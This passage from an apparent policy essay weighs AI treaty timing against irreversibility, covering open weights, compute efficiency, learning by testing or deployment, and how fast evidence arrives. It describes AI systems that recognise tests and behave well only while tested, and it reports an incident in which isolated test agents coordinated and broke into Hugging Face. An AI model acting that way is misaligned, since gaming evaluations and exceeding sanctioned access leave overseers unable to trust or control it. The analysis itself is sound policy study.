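The condition also gives signing too much credit if an early treaty might lose its grip anyway. Let s be the chance that, even with the treaty in force from the start, steering is lost by the second period. The condition becomes

3r + 5(q − s) > 1

Only the risk that signing removes counts in favour of signing. If q is 30 per cent and s is 15 per cent, signing removes 15 percentage points of risk, and with r = 0 the governments should wait. An early treaty that omits an important state or sets the wrong technical threshold could easily have a high s.

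### What each side of the AI debate counts

Sims's *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty* uses the example of Asian carp invading Lake Michigan to suggest that environmental disputes may persist partly because people disagree about how irreversible the damage is. The dispute over AI rules is similar, but the two sides also tend to focus on different irreversibilities.

Rinehart (2025) makes the case for waiting in *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a real option, since they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. An early rule uses up some of that flexibility and may be wrong. Rinehart is mainly concerned with American legislation, especially hurried state laws, but the argument also applies to a treaty. In the terms of the example, Rinehart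 emphasises a low r, and the argument also depends on a low q, because authority held in reserve is useful only if it will still work later.

Rinehart answers the objection that waiting is too dangerous by pointing out that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, as well as consumer protection law, product recalls and the courts. If those tools work, the government can do a lot without a new law, and q may be low. This is the best reply available to his side, and it is fairly persuasive for harms such as defective products or discrimination. It is weaker when the proposed rule is international, because an American recall can't stop a developer abroad. He adds that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. That can be right only if governments detect the danger while they can still respond effectively,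 which is again a claim about q.

Supporters of early limits, such as the campaigners at the UN weapons talks and Representative Ansari, warn instead against acting too late. Their argument about loss of steering may be correct, but a high q does not show how much harm a mistaken limit would do or whether anyone could lift it. In the treaty example, a 10 per cent chance of losing control does not justify signing if r is zero.

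Their best reply is that a pause is easier to reverse than the developments it prevents. Pindyck notes that society can recover more of a policy's cost when that cost is a stream of payments it can stop. Much of the cost of a pause fits this description, because developers can start training again when the pause ends, whereas nobody can recall published weights. A treaty that lapses unless its members renew it would raise r further. With r at one half, signing now would be the better choice in the example even if there were no risk of loss of steering. The benefits missed during the pause would still be lost, but the example already counts the first period's losses against the treaty.

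Defenders of waiting can answer that treaties are much harder to lift in practice than this suggests. Pindyck similarly doubts that governments could simply adjust a carbon tax every few years as they learn more, because adopting a policy and changing an existing one are both politically difficult. If AI treaties are similarly hard to change, r is low. But the same difficulty would also make it hard to adopt a treaty later, once there is more evidence, which is a reason to doubt the full 4.0 for waiting. Governments could reduce this problem without accepting any limit on AI yet, for instance by building the capacity to verify a treaty before they negotiate one.

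## What is hard to undo in AI and in the rules for it

Most effects of AI development and AI rules are harder to undo than a pause in training, which is easy to end, but easier to undo than the publication of model weights, which cannot be recalled. Researchers have good data on some of these effects, but they have mainly arguments about the outcomes that people fear most.

### Published weights

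Anyone who downloads a model's weights can copy them, run the model on their own computers and train it further. A developer that keeps the weights and offers the model through a website can still watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, takes account of this difference in its ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Providers must act when users get round a system's safeguards, but only as far as is reasonable given how they released it, for example as open source.

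GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. According to *Open-weight models*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, it turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Z.ai can't take that ability back, but Firefox's makers can limit the harm by delivering fixes faster. Other misuses, such as help with making a pathogen, may have no comparable defence.

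### How quickly other developers catch up

A treaty that binds a few leading companies works only while only those companies have the dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI estimates how long that lasts using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, the lag was around three months.

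How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the skill. In October 2026, GLM-5.3 scored as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. It also says that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may use open models through outside hosts that serve degraded versions.

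The lag also depends on developers' decisions to publish model weights, which they can change. Alibaba released the weights of its Qwen3-235B model in July 2025 but offered the larger Qwen3-Max, which followed in September, only through its own service. A rule against publishing the most capable models would therefore lengthen the lag from then on, but it would not affect models already in circulation.

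### Falling compute needs

A cap on training compute works only if dangerous models need very large training runs, which take place in data centres that inspectors can find. But developers keep reaching the same capability with less computation. In Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and scored 126 on the index in March 2023. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ and scored 148. A treaty from early 2023 that capped training at 10²⁵ operations would have stopped GPT-4 and allowed the far more capable Kimi K2.5.

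Estimates of the speed of this decline differ widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three of the lower ones. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated threefold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, reports somewhat higher rates, broadly consistent with earlier work. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a far higher figure.

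The table shows what these rates would mean for a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today.

| Estimate | Compute needed halves every | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7½ months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Amodei | 6 months | 6 × 10²³ |
| MIRI | 2 months | 3 × 10²¹ |

Much of the disagreement is about what to count. The essay from MIRI looks at the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and weights the levels subjectively. This method includes gains from distillation (training a model on a stronger model's output) and from further training after the main run, which studies of the main run alone leave out. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thought that benchmark scores exaggerate the gains, partly because developers increasingly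 tune their models to the tests, but agreed that threefold a year is too low an estimate of catch-up progress.

Catching up is what matters for a compute cap, because the cap fails once someone can build a dangerous model with less compute than it allows. The 60-fold figure may still be too high under a working cap, because distillation trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the cap would prevent some of those stronger models from being built.

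Researchers won't forget the better methods, so this change is permanent. Governments can lower the cap in response, if the treaty lets them act quickly enough. On the lower estimates, they would have to cut it by a factor of roughly 8 to 16 every two years just to keep the same models out.

### Economic dependence

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy in which each sector can adopt AI while society waits to see whether it causes a disaster. If the disaster comes, a sector that uses AI may be unable to go back. When AI would do more harm than good after a disaster, a sector should adopt it only if

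gain from using AI now > μ × λ × η × loss if disaster strikes

Here μ is the current probability that AI will ever lead to a disaster, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one is coming, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes the lasting damage and the output that the old technology would have produced.

If η is zero, the right-hand side is zero too, and every sector should adopt AI as soon as it is more productive. Irreversibility is therefore the model's only reason for going slowly. With a positive η, society should adopt AI gradually, usually speeding up only once it is fairly confident that no disaster is coming. When potential damage is large, AI that improves faster should eventually spread more slowly, because more capable systems also do more harm.

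Acemoglu and Lensman assume a value for η rather than measuring it. Their example is a school system that can't stop using chatbots even after they turn out to harm learning. A school could probably ban chatbots next term if pupils use them only for homework. A ban would be much harder after the school had rebuilt its courses around them and let some of its teachers go.

Late rules can also exempt products already on the market. Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk AI system before the rules apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, unless its design changes significantly. High-risk systems are those the EU regulates most strictly, such as software that screens job applicants. Postponing the rules gives more products time to qualify for the exemption, although AI products change often and may therefore lose it.

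### Concentrated power and loss of control

A company or government with much better AI than its rivals could use the resulting money or military advantage to stay ahead. Weaker parties would then have to reverse its lead. A country's courts can sometimes break up a dominant company, as when the US Supreme Court upheld the break-up of Standard Oil in 1911, but no court can do this to a powerful state.

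A short open-weight lag works against this kind of concentration because rivals can soon download a model nearly as good, but they would still need the chips to run it on the same scale. If a developer's best model also speeds up work on the next one, even four months could be a valuable lead. A ban on publishing weights would slow the spread of dangerous capabilities, but would also leave more power with the companies that already have them.

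Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they can't stop it. If the system runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can usually turn it off. If copies are running elsewhere, the problem is similar to that of published weights, except that the copies might also act to avoid deletion. The worst case, in which people never regain control, is permanent by definition, so the dispute is about how likely it is, and no one can estimate that from past cases.

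### What a rule leaves behind

Compliance spending is largely a sunk cost, and the Omnibus shows how it can grow. According to its recitals, which set out the reasons for the law, compliance became a heavier burden than expected because technical standards and national authorities were late. *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, by the Spanish law firm Garrigues, describes the postponement as arriving at the very last minute. The EU published the Omnibus on 24 July 2026, nine days before the original deadline of 2 August. By then, a company that had planned to be ready on time would have spent much of the money, though some of that spending, such as on better testing, may stay useful.

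A mistaken rule also delays the benefits of AI. The loss depends on whether the rule delays only the use of AI or its development too. Suppose that people discount the future at 5 per cent a year, and that the value of what AI produces grows by 4 per cent a year. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it. Waiting a year to adopt it then loses about 1 per cent of the total value of its output, before subtracting what the old technology produces in the meantime. If the rule also stops development for a year, every later improvement comes a year late and the loss rises to about 5 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and they are calculated as if society were one household that lives forever, which leaves out permanent losses to individuals.

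Rules create organisations with an interest in keeping them. The Omnibus eased several duties on companies, but it also widened the powers of the EU's AI Office. The office now supervises AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. Lawmakers want it to have enough permanent expert staff. Firms that certify AI systems also depend on the rules for business. These interests may make a mistaken rule harder to repeal in ten years, though they didn't keep the original deadline in place in 2026.

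Developers might also move to countries outside a treaty, but whether they would gain by moving depends on the rule. The EU applies the Council of Europe convention to companies that sell or use AI systems in the EU, according to the declaration in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. A company that moved abroad would still have to comply to sell there. A cap on training gives developers more reason to leave, because it applies where the data centre is. Once a company has built a data centre elsewhere, it has little reason to bring the work back. China has not signed the convention, and Chinese companies make several of the leading open-weight models, so some of the most important activity is already outside it.

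### Leaving a treaty and changing it

A state that joins the Council of Europe's (2024) convention on AI can withdraw by letter, and the withdrawal takes effect three to four months after the letter arrives. Amending the convention is much harder, because the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, must approve the amendment and every party must then accept it. A state that thinks a provision is mistaken can therefore leave on its own, but any other party can block a correction. However, each party can amend its declaration on how it will deal with private companies whenever it likes.

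The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 also lets a state leave on three months' notice, but the state must explain to the other parties and the UN Security Council which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. A state that leaves can still face penalties. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and came under UN sanctions after testing a nuclear device in 2006. An amendment needs a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

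Leaving a treaty also doesn't repeal the laws a state passed to carry it out. The EU applies the convention to companies through its own AI Act, which would stay in force if the EU left. A treaty's effects are therefore harder to undo when a state's own laws are hard to change.

### How the EU moved its own deadline

The AI Act's timetable proved fairly easy to change. The European Commission published the package containing the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and the Omnibus entered into force just over eight months later, on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. Duties for AI in products such as medical devices moved to August 2028. The National Law Review (2026) calls this the first substantive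 amendment to the Act and warns against reading it as a broad pause. The same law also tightened the rules by banning AI systems that make sexual images without consent.

This is good evidence that governments can postpone a binding rule before it takes effect. It is weaker evidence that they could lift one after ten years, because companies had not yet had to operate under the postponed duties.

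The EU also has a legislature. The Commission proposes a law, and the European Parliament and the member governments in the Council adopt it, usually by majority vote. A Council majority normally requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, and it binds the outvoted states. Under the convention, each new party adds another veto over amendments. If each party independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a sensible change, the chance that all accept is 77 per cent with five parties and 34 per cent with 21, the convention's current number of signatories. A treaty between the United States and China alone would have only two vetoes, but each country's main rival would hold one.

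Easy amendment also has disadvantages. If governments can postpone a rule days before its deadline, companies have less reason to prepare for it. Governments may also postpone rules that turn out to be necessary as readily as mistaken ones.

### From easily undone to permanent

The table orders the items by how hard they are to reverse, not by how much they matter. For example, money spent on compliance cannot be recovered, but the amount is limited. "Measured" means that the placement rests on data or a legal text.

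| Item | What undoing it would take | Place on the scale | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state's membership of the convention | Notice, then three to four months | Easily undone in law | Measured |
| An EU duty that does not yet apply | New legislation, which took about eight months | Fairly easily undone | Measured, from one case |
| Organisations with a stake in a rule | Overcoming their opposition | Costly to undo | Judgment |
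| Activity that moves to non-parties | Bringing back data centres and staff | Costly to undo | Judgment |
| Economic dependence on AI | Restoring old methods, sector by sector | Costly to nearly permanent | Judgment |
| A mistaken provision in the convention | Acceptance of an amendment by every party | Hard to undo | Procedure measured, difficulty judged |
| Concentration of power | Action by courts or weaker rivals | Hard to nearly permanent | Judgment |
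| Benefits forgone | Catching up later, where possible | Partly permanent | Judgment |
| Spread of capability | Ending new releases, with old ones still in circulation | Nearly permanent | Speed measured, permanence judged |
| Falling compute needs | Lowering the cap, since better methods remain known | Permanent | Speed measured but disputed, permanence judged |
| Compliance costs already paid | Nothing would recover them | Permanent | Judgment |
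| Published weights | Deleting every copy | Permanent | Judgment, with little dispute |
| Complete loss of control over AI | Nothing would reverse it | Permanent by definition | Judgment about whether it could happen |

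## Learning by waiting, by testing and by deployment

In the treaty example, waiting is worth 4.0 only because the governments know by the second period whether AI is dangerous. How they find out is left unspecified. They might learn it simply as time passes, but if somebody has to produce the knowledge, waiting alone won't provide it, and a rule that keeps AI out of use may also keep governments from learning whether it is dangerous.

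Learning is passive if information arrives with time, whatever the decision-maker does, and active if somebody has to produce the information by testing, research or deployment. Ordering the surveyor's report on the clay soil is active learning, because a householder who only waits until April will know no more about the soil than in winter.

To see how much this matters, suppose the governments have a third choice besides signing a permanent treaty or having no rule yet, which is to pause AI for the first period and lift the pause at no cost. Suppose also that waiting carries no risk of loss of steering.

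| Source of the information | Permanent treaty now | Pause, then decide | No rule yet, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 3.2 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| A test programme | 3.2 | 5.6 minus its cost | 4.0 minus its cost |
| Deployment only | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| None | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |

If governments can learn the truth just by waiting, the pause is best. It yields an expected 1.6 in the first period and lets them make an informed choice worth 4.0 in the second. If they can learn the truth only from deployment, they know no more after the pause than before it, and they do better to let AI spread and watch what happens. Two people can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is likely to be and what a treaty would achieve, but disagree about a pause because they differ on how governments will learn the truth.

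### The chance of learning in time

Governments may also look for the truth and not find it by the second period. Let λ be the chance that they know it by then. (Acemoglu and Lensman use the same letter for the rate at which a disaster arrives.) If the governments learn the truth, waiting is worth 4.0. If they don't, they sign on the old odds and get 1.6. Waiting is therefore worth

4.0λ + 1.6(1 − λ) = 1.6 + 2.4λ

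Waiting is worth more than the 3.2 for a permanent treaty only if λ, the chance of learning the truth, is above two thirds. With an even chance, waiting is worth 2.8.

If a test programme raised λ from 0.5 to 0.9, waiting would be worth 3.76. The governments should then wait and run the tests, provided the programme costs less than 3.76 − 3.2 = 0.56. A smaller programme that raised λ only to 0.6 would be worth nothing, because they would still do better to sign at once. If they had already ruled out signing early, the larger programme would be worth 0.96. A government that has decided for political reasons to wait should therefore be willing to pay more for testing than one that is still choosing whether to sign now or wait.

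Testing can also help governments that have already signed, if they can lift a mistaken treaty. If r is the probability that they can, signing now is worth 3.2 + 2.4rλ, because they must know that the treaty is mistaken before they lift it. When r is 0.5 and λ is 0.9, signing now is worth 4.28, which is more than the value of waiting with the same tests. A test programme is therefore a reason to delay if the treaty would ban the systems that researchers need to test, but not if the programme could run equally well under the treaty.

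### What economists know about produced information

Climate economists met this problem early. The planner modelled by Kelly and Kolstad (1999), in *Bayesian learning, growth, and pollution*, has to work out from the temperature record how strongly greenhouse gases warm the planet, while random weather obscures the signal. In a later model of the same kind, by Hwang, Tol and Hofkes, in *Active Learning and Optimal Climate Policy*, each year's reading divides the variance of the planner's estimate, a measure of how uncertain it is, by

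1 + (a × T)² × v / n

Here T is the warming so far, v is the current variance, n is the variance of the noise and a is a constant. More warming makes the reading clearer, so a planner who cuts emissions learns more slowly. Hwang and colleagues call this passive learning because it is a by-product of climate policy, but it counts as active under the definition used here, since the planner's actions affect what they learn.

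Hwang and colleagues model a government that learns about the climate by buying better instruments, since no government would deliberately warm the planet to learn more. They estimate that running the world's weather stations, ships and buoys for temperature readings cost about $450 million in 2005. The government in their model invests far more than the current level, learns faster and therefore sets a lower carbon tax. But better instruments can reduce only measurement error, which accounts for 36 per cent of the noise in their figures. The rest is natural variation. AI testing may have a similar limit, because some of the uncertainty is about what people will do with the systems.

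Earlier work on land had shown that if an owner can learn only by developing, and even a tiny development reveals the truth, then leaving all the land untouched is never the best choice. In *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, Attanasi and Montesano (2010) assume that information may also arrive without any development, and that it is more likely to arrive the larger the share of the land the owner develops. They define the testing value as the extra gain from being able to learn by developing.

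The chance to learn by clearing can lead an owner to clear less. In an illustrative case, keeping the whole forest costs 0.4 now and will prove next period to be worth either +1 or −0.5, with equal probability. The owner has an even chance of learning which without clearing anything. Clearing raises that chance, and clearing the whole forest makes it certain. An owner who could learn only by waiting would clear everything, because keeping the forest has an expected value of −0.025. An owner who can also learn by clearing does best to clear 60 per cent and keep the rest, which has an expected value of 0.02. If keeping the forest costs only 0.3, the chance to learn by clearing instead leads an owner who would have kept everything to clear a fifth.

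The result depends on the assumption that a test's chance of success rises in proportion to its size. For AI, it suggests that if limited trials are permitted, a government could choose them where it would otherwise have allowed full deployment or none at all.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: the truth comes with time

Economists who model AI have made opposite assumptions about where information comes from, which explains much of their disagreement about policy. Acemoglu and Lensman's case for gradual adoption assumes that society learns as time passes, with each year without a disaster making it a little more confident that AI is safe. On their account, the sectors where AI could do the least damage should adopt it first.

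In the main numerical example, AI initially has a 20 per cent chance of leading to a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to arrive. Half the sectors using AI when the disaster strikes can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if AI raises the growth rate of the technology by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises the rate by 1.8 points.

These long delays depend on the assumption that the disaster arrives at the same rate however many sectors use AI. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for cyber attacks, which one group can carry out with one system, but less so for mass unemployment, another harm they have in mind. An economy that barely uses AI could go decades without mass unemployment and learn very little about whether wider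 use would cause it. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, and leave the question to later work.

### Gans: only deployment teaches

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) models learning by deployment rather than by waiting. A planner chooses how widely society uses AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that uses AI, so a planner who allows no AI in that period learns nothing.

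With the treaty example's payoffs, AI is worth 4 a period if it is harmless and −10 if it is dangerous. Without the prospect of learning, the planner should allow it if the probability of danger is below 0.29. With learning, and if society can stop using AI once it proves harmful, the planner should allow it up to a probability of 0.44, accepting an expected loss at first to gain information. (The draft's general formula has a sign error, so these figures come from the payoffs behind it.) These match the earlier thresholds for signing the treaty because governments that put off signing let AI spread and decide afterwards, as Gans's planner does.

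If society can't stop using AI, the planner should limit its use. When the probability of danger is 20 per cent, a planner who expects to learn nothing would allow full use, while one who learns from deployment should allow 80 per cent of full use. When the probability is 30 per cent, the prospect of learning raises the best level of use from zero to 47 per cent. At 40 per cent, the probability in the treaty example, the best level is zero even with learning. The case for learning by deployment is therefore strongest where governments can still withdraw the technology, and it gives little support to publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

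Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use. By contrast, researchers can study whether a model helps someone make a pathogen before releasing the model. Gans similarly argues that laboratory results carry over when a system works the same way outside, as with many drugs and building materials, but can miss effects that appear only once many people have changed their behaviour. He also finds that when society can reverse adoption, deploying AI to learn and investing in ways to limit its harm are partly substitutes, because a government that can limit the harm gains less from discovering it early.

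### Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles: a small test may be enough

Governments may not need full deployment to learn from real users. In the model of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a developer can first release an AI system to a limited group, which is known as beta testing. The chance that the test produces information is

(number of users / κ)^α

where κ is the number of users that would make it certain and α is less than one. The first users therefore teach more than later ones. If α is 0.1, a test with one per cent of κ produces information 63 per cent of the time. If α is 0.5, it does so 10 per cent of the time. Under Gans's proportional rule, which corresponds to an α of one, the figure would be one per cent. Whether governments have to accept wide exposure in order to learn depends largely on this number, and nobody has measured it for AI.

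In the model, unregulated developers release too widely because other people bear much of the harm and because developers are assumed to be more optimistic than society. A tax on actual damage doesn't fully correct this, since an optimistic developer expects to owe little. A tax on expected damage would have to account for the developer's beliefs, which the developer would have a reason to misstate. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow full release or require a test, then uses the test results to approve or withdraw the system. An earlier version of the paper, Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023), found regulatory approval or mandatory testing insufficient and preferred to combine testing with liability for harm. The recommendation changed between versions, which is a reason not to rely heavily on either one.

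The model also assumes that the regulator can end the test. A developer can end a test of a system on its own servers, and Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model in April 2026 as an example. In their model, information from the test has no use once a release is irreversible. They also judge the outcome by the regulator's beliefs. An international treaty may have no single regulator, and governments that disagree about the danger would first have to agree on whose interpretation of the results to use.

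A limited test also has to teach something that still holds at full scale. Tewari (2026), who works at a venture capital firm, makes this point in *Pilot Early, Commit Late* about companies deciding whether to install AI. The paper shows that a pilot beats plain waiting exactly when the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Faster progress in AI can make a pilot more attractive while making full installation less attractive. Governments could test a rule in the same way, for instance by trying incident reporting with a few companies, if the lessons would transfer to a treaty.

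### When exposure is the price of learning

Deployment that teaches governments about AI can also make it harder to control. In the treaty example, q is the chance of loss of steering during the delay. For values of q up to 0.4, waiting is worth

1.6 + 2.4λ − 4q

The test programme raises λ to 0.9, which makes waiting worth 3.76. Signing now is again the better choice if q is above 14 per cent.

The formula can also be used to weigh what wider deployment teaches against the exposure it adds. Suppose wider deployment raises the chance of learning the truth by 10 percentage points. That gain is worth 0.24, and a 6-point rise in the chance of losing control would cancel it. A closed laboratory test that adds the same 10 points to λ without affecting q is better. Governments that need evidence from real use can reduce the exposure by starting with few users, as Project Syndicate's *The Right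 Way to Regulate AI* recommends instead of a pause. They can also limit the pace of development while evidence comes in from use and with time.

### Learning that misleads

New information can also move governments away from the truth for years, a possibility the discussion so far has left out. "Negative Learning", a 2008 paper by the climate scientists Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster, describes several cases of this, including the ozone layer. In the early 1980s, better measurements of chemical reactions led scientists to lower their estimates of how much ozone industrial gases would destroy. In 1985, British researchers reported a deep seasonal hole over Antarctica. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds, so improving the rest of the chemistry had made scientists more confident in the wrong answer.

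People can also reason correctly and still move away from the truth. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, society's estimate of the chance of disaster falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to 3 per cent after 40. If a disaster is coming, there is still a 14 per cent chance that it takes more than 40 years. In those cases it strikes when society is most confident and uses AI almost everywhere. Gradual adoption is still the best policy on average, given what society could know. The ozone scientists had a different problem. Their models left out the possibility that mattered, and more data of the same kind could not have added it.

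Tests can mislead in the same way if a dangerous system sometimes passes. Let m be the chance of that, and suppose that safe systems always pass. If m is 20 per cent, a pass lowers the probability of danger from 40 to about 12 per cent, which is low enough for the governments to stay out of the treaty. They then sign in only 80 per cent of the cases in which they should, and waiting is worth

4 × (1 − 0.2) = 3.2

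This equals the value of signing now, so even if waiting does not reduce the ability to steer, it is better only if the tests catch more than 80% of dangerous systems.

Overconfidence in the tests makes the results worse. Free information is sure not to hurt on average only when governments know how reliable it is, and governments that trust every pass do not. If m is 70 per cent, such governments get 1.2 from waiting, less than the 1.6 they would get by ignoring the tests and signing late.

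### Systems that recognise a test

An AI system that can detect when it is being tested may behave well during the test and differently in use. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because training may have rewarded good behaviour in situations that look like tests. Regulators faced a simpler version of this problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the official emissions test and cut pollution only while it lasted. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road.

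Repeating the test does little to help if a dangerous system passes because it recognises tests of that type, since it will pass the later tests for the same reason. If such a system has a 20 per cent chance of passing one test, its chance of passing three in a row is still near 20 per cent, compared with less than one per cent if the results were independent. A government that counts the passes as separate evidence will become far too confident that the system is safe.

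Testers can try to make their tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, or examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. They can also watch it after a limited release, though learning from deployment always involves some exposure to harm. They can't estimate m from the passes alone, because a safe system and a dangerous one that recognises the test produce the same results. To learn how often their tests fail, they need an independent way of finding dangerous systems that passed.

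## How fast evidence arrives compared with AI progress and diplomacy

Even a reliable test helps only if governments get the result while they can still act on it. AI systems change noticeably within months, studies of their risks take weeks to years, and most treaties take years.

### How fast AI improves

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. METR researchers introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The best models then had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later estimates show faster growth. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The United Nations' *Preliminary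 Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of 6.6 months for the earlier trend and 4.6 months since October 2024.

In one year, the time horizon grows about threefold if it doubles every seven months, sixfold if it doubles every 4.6 months, and seventeenfold if it doubles every 89 days. The fastest figure is the least certain because it covers a short period and because METR corrected a mistake in March 2026 that had affected its measurements, according to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks are mostly self-contained software problems, and AI agents do worse on messier work. The doubling times therefore show how fast models are gaining one kind of skill, and the danger from those models could grow faster or slower.

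Benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, also become outdated quickly. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, 2,500 questions chosen to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks, including 43 per cent of those released in the previous two years. These shares depend heavily on how the method allows for chance. Suppose a test has 400 questions, the best model scores 90 per cent and the fifth-best scores 85. The method treats the 400 questions as only 20, so the gap could easily be luck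 and the test counts as highly saturated. If all 400 questions counted, saturation would be low. When Akhtar and colleagues counted every question, only 18 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although the ranking from most to least saturated hardly changed.

### How fast evidence about risk arrives

METR's test suite reached its limit about 14 months after the paper that introduced the time horizon. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks. Adding longer tasks is slow because METR times most of them by paying human experts to do them. A single evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and METR skips some models.

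Experiments with people take longer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that resembles making a virus. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants worked without human guidance. Of these, 76 could use only the internet, and the other 77 also had the leading chatbots, with some safety filters switched off. Four people in the chatbot group completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet-only group.

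With so few completions, the trial could have detected only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps.

The results appeared in February 2026, about eight months after the trial began. By December 2026, the models in the trial were at least 16 months old. If the time horizon for software tasks kept doubling every 4.6 months, it grew about elevenfold in those 16 months. Models' skill in biology may have grown more slowly, but no comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published.

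Accidents can produce evidence faster. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. On 26 August, about six weeks after the attack, OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their investigations. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they had attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

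The investigations showed that this kind of isolation can fail and that hundreds of agents can then coordinate. One incident can't show how often this would happen or whether people could stop more capable agents. Governments got this evidence only after the break-in.

Governments may learn of a danger later than developers do. The United Nations panel notes that government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading companies also use more capable systems internally than they offer to the public.

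### What the evidence has narrowed

The evidence is strongest on cyber attacks. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. With help from advanced models, Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. There is now little doubt that AI can find serious flaws, or that criminals use it. But the decision whether to restrict these systems depends more on whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, which Bengio and colleagues still consider uncertain.

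In biology, the trial makes it unlikely that the chatbots of mid-2025 greatly increased what beginners could do in a laboratory. It doesn't show what newer models can do, or how much they would help someone with training. The UN panel says the extent of the risk from engineered pathogens remains poorly understood.

Evidence on how AI affects jobs is mixed. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data show almost no effect. More data of this kind may show how labour markets differ without settling how AI will affect employment in general.

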